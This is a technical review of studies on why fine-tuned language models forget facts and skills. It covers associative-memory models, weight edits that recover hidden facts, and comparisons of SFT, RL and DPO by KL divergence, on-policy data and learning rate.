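Researchers pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, on facts about two groups of 2,000 fictional people. They randomly split the possible answers to each question in half and gave each group one half, so people in group A might come from one set of cities and people in group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on facts about 500 new people without showing it any of the old facts.

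When the new answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When all the new answers came from group B's half, recall of group A fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Recall of group B stayed mostly intact. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer first among group A's answers for 86% of the group A facts. It got most of these facts wrong because an answer from group B's half scored higher.

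To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory, a network that returns a stored value when it receives a key. Suppose an invented person in group A, Ana Reyes, comes from Boston. The key represents "Ana Reyes, hometown" and the value is "Boston". They write the key for fact $i$ as

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all keys share, just as all questions about hometowns have something in common, and $e_i$ is a random part unique to each fact. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state $h_i=W_1k_i$. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalisation) and multiplies it by a second matrix to get a score for each possible answer.

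**Collapse.** Training on a new fact $b$ moves its hidden state in the direction $-\delta_b$, which reduces the error on that fact. But the same weights produce every hidden state, so the hidden state of an old fact $a$ moves too. With $n_B$ new facts, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}=-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\;\approx\;-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Each correction to a new fact carries over to an old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The unique parts of two keys hardly overlap, so every overlap is close to $\alpha$. All the old hidden states therefore move together by the common shift, which is $\alpha$ times the average correction, $-\bar\delta_B$.

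The shift is large only if the new facts need similar corrections. At first, the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. If all the correct answers are in group B's half, every correction pushes the guesses towards that half. If the correct answers are in both halves, the corrections largely cancel out.

For example, suppose that for Ana Reyes the network gives a score of 6 to Boston and 3 to Denver, both group A cities, and 2 to Chicago, a group B city. If these are the only options, Boston has a probability of 94%. If the common shift adds 6 to the score of every group B city, Chicago rises to 88% and Boston falls to 12%. Boston is still 20 times as likely as Denver, and removing the shift would restore the original answer.

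Normalisation can reverse the shift. If the shift has length $s$ and the part of the hidden state specific to one fact has length $\sigma$, the specific part makes up $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ of the total length after rescaling. That is 100% when there is no shift but only 32% when $s$ is three times $\sigma$, so a large shift obscures the network's information about individual people.

At first this reduces the training loss, because the specific parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned those people individually, the shift gets in the way of correct answers, and training shrinks it. With some simplifying assumptions, the length of the shift changes at the rate

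$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,\big(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}\big)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The quantity $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Early in training, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so the shift grows. Later, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive, so it shrinks. Without normalisation, the right-hand side is just $\alpha\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. Nothing then pulls the shift back, and in simulations the old facts never recovered.

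The collapse comes first because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns the individual facts. In the simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The shared part of the corrections reached every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while the correction for a single fact reached its own hidden state with a weight of 1/128, 64 times smaller.

In **erosion**, corrections for individual new facts also move the old hidden states slightly, each in a different direction. These movements add up, and normalisation doesn't reverse them. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. Erosion therefore overwrites particular old facts with particular new ones, which is forgetting in the ordinary sense.

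### Removing the common shift from trained models

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the facts back. Palit and colleagues tested this in the Transformer by averaging the change in answer scores over all old facts about the same attribute, then subtracting that average from the scores for each fact. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. The subtraction is the same for every person, so it can't have supplied anyone's hometown, and that information must still have been in the network.

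This first Transformer lacked the feedforward layers that language models normally have. In a version with those layers, recall of group A fell only to 53%, recovered to 93% and later fell to 75%. Subtracting the average change raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, on documents about either invented people or real but little-known products. They tracked 422 real-world facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. The new facts were the invented people's randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or the names of the products' manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

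The prompts for real facts vary too much for a single average, so the researchers edited the weights instead. For each weight matrix, they found the direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most and removed the change along that direction.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
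| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The edit also made the model fail to recall many of the new facts, so it could partly be undoing the fine-tuning. For the products, the edited model at step 400 recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. When the unedited model first reached 66% on the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones. The edit therefore beat stopping early by seven points, much less than the 24-point gain in the table.

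Old facts recovered during ordinary training only when the new facts were about invented people. In the product data, a product's name can hint at its manufacturer, as a car model's name does, so the common shift keeps helping the model choose and training never removes it. Palit and colleagues note that the two kinds of data also differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model.

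In both runs, recall of the old facts briefly rose to about 93% before it fell. The model initially got 54 of the old facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers, but a continuation that was not one of those answers was more probable. Training on documents full of facts made the model more likely to continue with an answer.

### When stored knowledge does fade

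Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found that a model loses a behaviour quickly and the internal representations that support it more slowly. They pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It almost stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before the representations deteriorated, but relearning was much harder afterwards.

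In experiments with an artificial grammar, the model stopped producing certain patterns after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It lost the underlying representations after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make the first change take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many.

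Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates. The distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the number of steps if the updates keep pointing the same way, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss.

In the associative memory, by contrast, particular new facts cause the erosion. Either process could operate in a language model, and both take longer than the initial collapse. The length of training therefore matters when interpreting a recovery test, because facts that can still be recovered after 150 steps of fine-tuning might be gone after 15,000.

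### Causal tracing before and after post-training

Recovery experiments treat the model mostly as a black box. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, comparing each base model with an SFT version and the developer's finished Instruct version. They used causal tracing, which finds the parts of a network that affect its answer to a factual question.

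The method runs the model three times. First, the model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its hidden state at each token and layer. Next, it reads a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt contains worked examples, so the model responds to each statement with "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the third run, it reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with the matching one from the true statement. Each replacement gets the score

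$$M=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 5% for the Seattle statement, the score is −2.9. If replacing the hidden state at the word "Seattle" in one layer raises the probability to 80%, the score becomes 1.4, so that location evidently carries information about the city that the model uses later. Du and colleagues repeated this for every token and layer to produce a map, which they averaged over many pairs of statements.

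The maps hardly changed after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the base Llama model's map had correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 with those of its SFT and Instruct versions. Most of the Mistral correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00. The exception was −0.08, for a Mistral SFT model that classified most false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true, so the method could not produce a useful measurement.

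Similar maps don't show that the facts are intact. A model that now placed Seattle in France might still look up the city in the same layers. Averaging could also hide losses. The Llama map for cities averages results from 238 pairs, so if training had erased 12 of those facts, the average effect at an important location might change by about 5%. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range, which could hide even that change. They also set the lower half of the range to zero, so any two maps agree wherever replacing a hidden state has little effect.

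They next moved hidden states between models. Putting the base model's hidden state for a true statement into the post-trained model nearly always had the expected effect, but putting the post-trained model's hidden state into the base model often didn't. They conclude that the old representations still work after post-training, but that post-training adds new ones that the base model can't use. This experiment is closer to a test of content, but because the base model computed the hidden state it supplied, the result doesn't show that the post-trained model could have produced the same information itself.

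Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They took the average difference between the base model's hidden states for true and false statements and used it to classify statements from the *Instruct* model's hidden states. For Llama, this classifier was 81% to 99% accurate on six sets of statements, and always within four percentage points of one built from the Instruct model. The Instruct model's hidden states must therefore still distinguish true statements from false ones in these sets, in much the same way as the base model's. The corresponding direction for refusing harmful requests did change substantially. But the statements were simple and already contained the answer, so the experiment tests recognition. An obscure fact could become hard to recall without affecting the results.

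### Circuits after RL and after SFT

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether online RL disturbs a model's internal workings less than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued from the SFT model with a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct answers. In each model, they looked for the circuit behind its answers to chemistry questions. A circuit is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

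| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 100% |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 | 68% |

The RL stage started from the SFT model, so the higher overlap suggests that RL restored some heads that SFT had dropped from the circuit. But the RL model's outputs were further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

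The overlap figures should be compared with chance, because the original circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads and even an unrelated circuit would share many of them. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT overlap is only six points above chance. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit or the search gives unstable results. Repeating the search on the unchanged original model would help to tell which.

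The circuits also concern the subject the model was training on, so they provide limited evidence about facts from other subjects. Rojas Nunez and colleagues did not analyze feedforward layers, and they leave factual recall to future work. Earlier research has linked stored facts to feedforward layers in particular, so the attention heads could change substantially while the facts stay in place.

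### How far the findings apply to preference training

Of the studies above, only the one by Du and colleagues covers preference training. It includes Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta made using both SFT and DPO, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The recovery experiments all used SFT. Zheng and colleagues and Palit and colleagues trained models on new facts, Chen, Wang and colleagues used medical questions, and Luo and colleagues used a narrower range of text. The RL in the circuit comparison rewarded correct answers and didn't involve human preferences.

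Research on DPO suggests that it often redirects existing abilities without removing them, although the examples aren't about facts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which DPO made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the regions associated with toxic text. Those regions remained, and reactivating them could bring the toxic text back.

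*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO to rely more on text in the prompt. Before DPO, the researchers identified a direction in the model's hidden states linked to this behaviour. Adding that direction to the pre-DPO model produced 35% of the improvement from DPO, and subtracting it from the DPO-trained model suppressed the improvement.

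DPO may also change a model's internal activity less than online RL does. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to its solutions to mathematics problems. PPO and GRPO generally made these contributions stronger and more varied, while DPO's effects were weaker or inconsistent. But the analysis covered only problems that each model solved both before and after training, which excludes anything it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues found that online RL can also bring suppressed facts back into a model's default answers.

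The associative-memory account suggests that preference training might hide facts only if the preference pairs push many answers in the same direction, away from the correct ones. General preference data cover many subjects, so they probably don't favour one set of names over another. They are more likely to favour a style, such as full sentences or cautious openings. A shift towards that style across many answers could make a model fail an exact-match test or decline to answer, even if it still ranked the right name above the wrong ones. This is a guess based on SFT, and the account doesn't include DPO's push against rejected responses.

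Brief retraining could test the guess directly. The 70B Tülu model scored 2.3 points lower on PopQA after DPO. Researchers could collect the questions it answered correctly only before DPO, retrain the post-DPO model for one pass on half of them, and test it on the rest. To see how much practice alone improves the score, they would also need to give the pre-DPO model the same retraining and test it on questions it had never answered correctly. If the post-DPO model recovered lost answers much more often than the pre-DPO model got new ones right, DPO had mostly made the lost answers harder to reach rather than erased them.

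## Why do some training methods forget less than others?

In most direct comparisons, online RL has caused less forgetting than SFT, but researchers disagree about why. RL may change the model's outputs less, it may benefit from training on the model's own responses, or its loss may stop updating the model when a response needs no further change. These explanations overlap, because a model trained on its own responses, or with a loss whose updates shrink over time, will usually stay closer to the original model. Differences in learning rate make several comparisons hard to interpret, and almost none of the experiments tested closed-book recall.

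### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and a coding test.

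A method can appear to forget little because it has learned little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. As RL improved that accuracy, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whichever method they used. The best was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

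$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

KL divergence, computed with the original model first, becomes large when the trained model stops producing responses that the original produced. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models fine-tuned on school mathematics, whose helpfulness and safety scores fell as their KL divergence from the starting model grew.

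### A toy task with many correct answers

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat thousands of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version called ParityMNIST. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

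RL rewarded every answer with the right parity. SFT used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Both methods can reach high accuracy, but they can end up at very different distances from the original network. Here is an invented example for an image of an even digit:

| Network | Probability of 0 | Each of 2, 4, 6, 8 | Each odd digit | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
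| Original | 16% | 16% | 4% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, still uses all even digits | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned to answer 0 | 98.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.11 |

Both fine-tuned networks are right 99% of the time, but one has moved about seven times as far by this measure.

In the real toy experiment, RL and SFT runs fell on a single curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Two different sets of SFT labels produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same relation between KL divergence and forgetting. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

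| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, with more emphasis on weights that matter to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Squared-distance measure of output change (L2) | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 0.55 |
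| Change in hidden activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The relation between KL divergence and forgetting would probably be weaker than 0.96 elsewhere. The data points, about 500 per method, included checkpoints from the middle of runs, and both KL divergence and forgetting tend to grow as a run continues. This shared growth can't be the whole explanation for the strong relation, because weight change also tends to grow during a run and was a much weaker predictor of forgetting.

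In a stronger test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the SFT labels. For each image, they calculated the answer probabilities that were closest to the original network's while still being perfectly accurate, and drew the labels from those. In the invented example, this "oracle" would give each even digit 20%. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So at least in the toy task, SFT can preserve old skills as well as RL does if its labels don't pull the network far from the original.

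### Why online RL stays close

A simple example shows why RL with a reward of 1 or 0 might stay near the original model. Suppose that when asked who was president in 2006, a model answers "Bush" 30% of the time, a full sentence naming Bush 30% of the time, and "Clinton" 40% of the time. If we remove the wrong answers and rescale the rest, the two correct answers get 50% each. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions with no wrong answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, measured as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{original})$. In this example, the divergence is $-\log 0.6=0.51$. SFT on full sentences alone would also remove the wrong answers, but the divergence would be $-\log 0.3=1.20$.

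They describe RL as repeating two steps. One rescales the model's current correct answers, as above, and the other moves the model towards the result. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent, and $P^*$ is the set of distributions that achieve perfect reward. RL therefore ends at the closest solution with perfect reward, even with no KL penalty in its loss.

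The proof assumes a finite set of responses, each either right or wrong, and a model that can represent a perfect solution. Each step must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite amount. $\Pi$ must also be an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient geometry. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't form one. Finally, the proof requires every distribution in the family to give every response some probability. Taken literally, this conflicts with the assumption that the model can represent a perfect solution, which would give wrong responses zero probability, so the theorem makes more sense as a description of what the model approaches.

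Even then, the theorem covers only the prompts used in training. It doesn't explain why staying close to the original model on chemistry questions should protect facts about presidents, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for the mechanism. The theorem also concerns minimising a divergence whose first argument is the trained model, whereas their best predictor of forgetting has the original model as its first argument.

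### Where the training responses come from

RL differs from SFT both in using the model's own responses and in pushing bad responses down. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry task. A simpler RL method, "1–0 Reinforce", samples from the current model but only imitates the correct responses. SimPO, an offline preference method, prefers the GPT-4o answers used for SFT to incorrect ones from another model:

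$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)$$

The simpler RL method behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Both RL methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. This suggests that on-policy data matter more than making bad responses less likely, but the evidence comes from one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

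Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the others, as well as on harder mathematics and safety. For SFT, they used correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the rest, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A negative drop is an improvement.

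| Trained on | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE, an older RL method, scales each response's gradient update by its raw reward instead of comparing that reward with those of other responses. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little, so GRPO's comparison of responses doesn't seem necessary for preventing forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

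Some of the losses after SFT look too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, and a Qwen model's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. These models may have started to treat every prompt as a number puzzle, like the medical model that gave badly formatted answers to trivia questions. Chen, Razin and colleagues did not try to recover the missing abilities, so their results can't show whether the abilities were erased or the models had stopped using them.

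### How fresh the responses must be

Self-SFT, as Chen, Razin and colleagues call it, samples responses from the starting model once and trains the model on the correct ones for two epochs. This still caused severe forgetting. By the later steps, the model had changed somewhat since generating those responses.

Iterative-SFT trains a model on new responses that it generates at the start of every epoch. On instruction following and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the forgetting without generating new responses at every training step.

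DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, which become less on-policy as training continues, even if the starting model wrote them. If forgetting depended only on where the responses came from, models trained with DPO should often forget a good deal.

Training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee a small change either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a method in which the model writes a response and a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt supplies target probabilities for each token. Training moves the model towards these targets, which need not be the closest ones to its starting point that achieve the same success rate, so the model can change more than necessary.

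### A simulation with two humps

RL forgets less than SFT, which is a little surprising because their objectives are usually thought to imply the opposite. SFT minimises the "forward" KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target distribution. This strongly penalises a model for leaving out anything the target contains. RL with a KL penalty minimises the "reverse" KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which penalises such omissions less. On the usual view, SFT should therefore be better at keeping old behaviour.

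Chen, Razin and colleagues used a simulation to show how the opposite can happen. They placed all possible responses on a line. In the target distribution, a large hump at −3 represented old knowledge and held 75% of the probability, while a smaller hump at 3.5 represented the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old hump, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the model could form only one hump, it had to move that hump from the old position to the new one. By the time it had learned the new task, forward KL had lost 0.64 of overlap and reverse KL 0.70, as the usual view predicts. When the model had two humps, with the smaller one starting at 0.5, reverse KL moved the small hump to the new task and left the large one almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the small hump and took probability from the large one, losing 0.12 of overlap.

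The simulation shows that the usual view can fail, but the comparison was uneven because forward KL used a learning rate of 0.15 and reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL did not learn the new task within 1,000 steps, though it might have with more. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was further from the small hump.

The simulation also gives SFT and RL the same target, although their targets usually differ in practice. SFT trains the model to write like whoever wrote the responses, whereas RL with a KL penalty trains it toward a reweighted version of the original model. This difference could affect forgetting more than the direction of the divergence does.

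### When distance fails to predict forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues also tested the proposed link between KL divergence and forgetting, and found a correlation of 0.52 across two models, three methods and three tasks. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every case, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. SFT and Self-SFT fit that prediction less well. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a smaller divergence than SFT (39.3 versus 48.4) but lost more points on other tasks (34.6 versus 28.9).

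The 0.52 is not directly comparable with the earlier $R^2$ of 0.71 because it measures a straight-line relation over only 18 results, pooled from tasks with very different scales. For the Qwen model, SFT's divergence was 9.2 on MMLU but 846.6 on Countdown. Such pooling could make a relation that holds within each task look weak. The reversals within a task are better evidence that distance isn't the only factor in forgetting, although each divergence is estimated from only 100 prompts.

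*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between drift and forgetting in a small experiment that measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy rather than KL divergence. An SFT run and an on-policy distillation run had almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092) but retained 83% and 95% of earlier performance, respectively. An RL run with similar drift forgot even less. The circuit comparison by Rojas Nunez and colleagues showed a similar mismatch between KL divergence and internal change.

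Part of the problem may be the choice of prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that uses KL divergence on prompts from the *old* task. If each response gets a score between 0 and 1, then

$$|\text{change in average score}|\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))}\Big]$$

If the divergence is 0.0002 on every factual question, accuracy can change by at most two percentage points. At 0.02, the limit is 20 points. Actual forgetting can be much smaller, because harmless changes in wording also raise the divergence. A small divergence on chemistry prompts doesn't limit forgetting on questions about presidents, where the model may have changed more. Divergence on the new task is easier to measure because developers already have the prompts, but it is only an indirect sign of whether the model retains old facts.

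### Updates that cancel out

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. SFT lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 48.3%.

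Other researchers describe Lai and colleagues' explanation in different ways. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, the explanation is learning from negative examples. According to Chen, Razin and colleagues, it is a form of advantage estimation, GRPO's comparison of each response with the average. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Lai and colleagues credit selective updates. If all eight sampled responses to a question get the same reward, none is better than average, so GRPO makes no reward-based update. SFT always trains the model towards the given answer, even if the model already knows it or is far from being able to produce it.

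The paper describes this account as empirically motivated, not proven, and one of its own results fits the account poorly. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points when the researchers removed questions that the model never answered correctly before training, on the grounds that such questions add noise.

Selective updating may also help explain the success of REINFORCE, even though REINFORCE doesn't compare responses with an average. Suppose it samples from the current model and every response to a question is correct. REINFORCE raises the probability of each response it samples, and it samples responses in exact proportion to their probabilities. These updates cancel on average, because the probabilities can't all rise at once. If every response is wrong, the reward is zero and there is no update. Responses sampled from an older version of the model break the cancellation, because their frequencies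 no longer match the current model's probabilities. Selective updating may therefore be part of how on-policy data prevent forgetting.

Lai and colleagues' results also show how much the test format can matter. Another RL method, ReMax, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering, but raised it by 1.0 point when the model answered directly. The weights were the same in both tests, so the drop is unlikely to come from lost facts.

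### The loss and its reference model

If the source of the responses determined how much a model forgets, changing only the loss should make little difference. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) tested this with about 4,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3 8B had answered incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected each answer with as few edits as possible, so the corrections stayed close to Qwen's own writing. Lin and Han then trained Qwen on the same data with several losses and tested its instruction following with IFEval.

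SFT on the corrected answers lowered the IFEval score from 83.0% to 80.0%. DPO, with the original wrong answers as the rejected responses, raised it to 84.7%. To find out whether the rejected responses were responsible, Lin and Han designed a loss that uses only the corrected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward-SFT}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)$$

Here $\rho(y_w)$ is the same ratio to the reference model as in the DPO loss. The score was 83.7%, so this loss avoided the drop without using any rejected responses.

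Lin and Han explain the result by the strength of each update. SFT gives every response a constant weight. Reward-SFT uses the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\log\rho(y_w))$, which shrinks as the response becomes more likely, much as DPO's does. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls from 0.05 to 0.012 when the response's log-probability has risen by 20. Lin and Han call this an "elastic tether", and it works like early stopping applied to each response separately.

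The learning rates weaken this evidence. Lin and Han ran SFT at $5\times10^{-6}$ but their own method, which uses a related loss, at $1\times10^{-6}$. They list no separate rates for DPO and Reward-SFT. If those also ran at the lower rate, smaller steps could explain some or all of the three- to five-point difference. Their main measure also concerns instructions, not facts. Their own method gained 4.0 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 0.5 on TruthfulQA, but they did not test the SFT model on either.

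Shenfeld and colleagues found that a smaller KL divergence went with less forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found only that RL on fresh responses did well without an explicit KL penalty. Lin and Han say their finding contradicts earlier work that found KL divergence unable to reduce forgetting, but neither of these papers reported that. Lin and Han's finding is compatible with Chen, Razin and colleagues' if on-policy sampling already keeps the model close to its starting point, while training on stored responses needs a KL penalty to do so.

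### The learning rate

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small "student" models to match the next-token probabilities of larger "teachers" on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied the learning rate separately from whether the student or the teacher generated the responses, and trained with either forward or reverse KL divergence.

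At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the responses made much less difference, and across a range of learning rates on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's responses usually caused slightly *less* forgetting. With forward KL, both rates gave about the same accuracy on the new tasks.

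This is strong evidence that on-policy data are not always necessary, but it may not apply to ordinary SFT. Each teacher belonged to the same model family as its student, so its writing was probably fairly familiar to the student. The student also trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a gentler target than a single correct token from an unrelated model.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) suggests how the learning rate and the source of the training text could interact. It derives an upper limit on forgetting per step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. If text from another model has an average loss of 2.0 per token and the model's own text has a loss of 0.5, the limit is twice as high for the other model's text. Halving the learning rate for that text would make the two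 limits equal. Actual forgetting can be anywhere below the limit, so this doesn't show that unfamiliar text causes twice as much forgetting.

The learning rate could account for part of the gap in some comparisons of SFT and RL, but not in all of them:

| Study | SFT learning rate | Rate for the method that forgot less |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ |
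| Chen, Razin and colleagues, 7B and 8B models | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Lai and colleagues | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Lin and Han, Qwen3 8B | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ for their own method |

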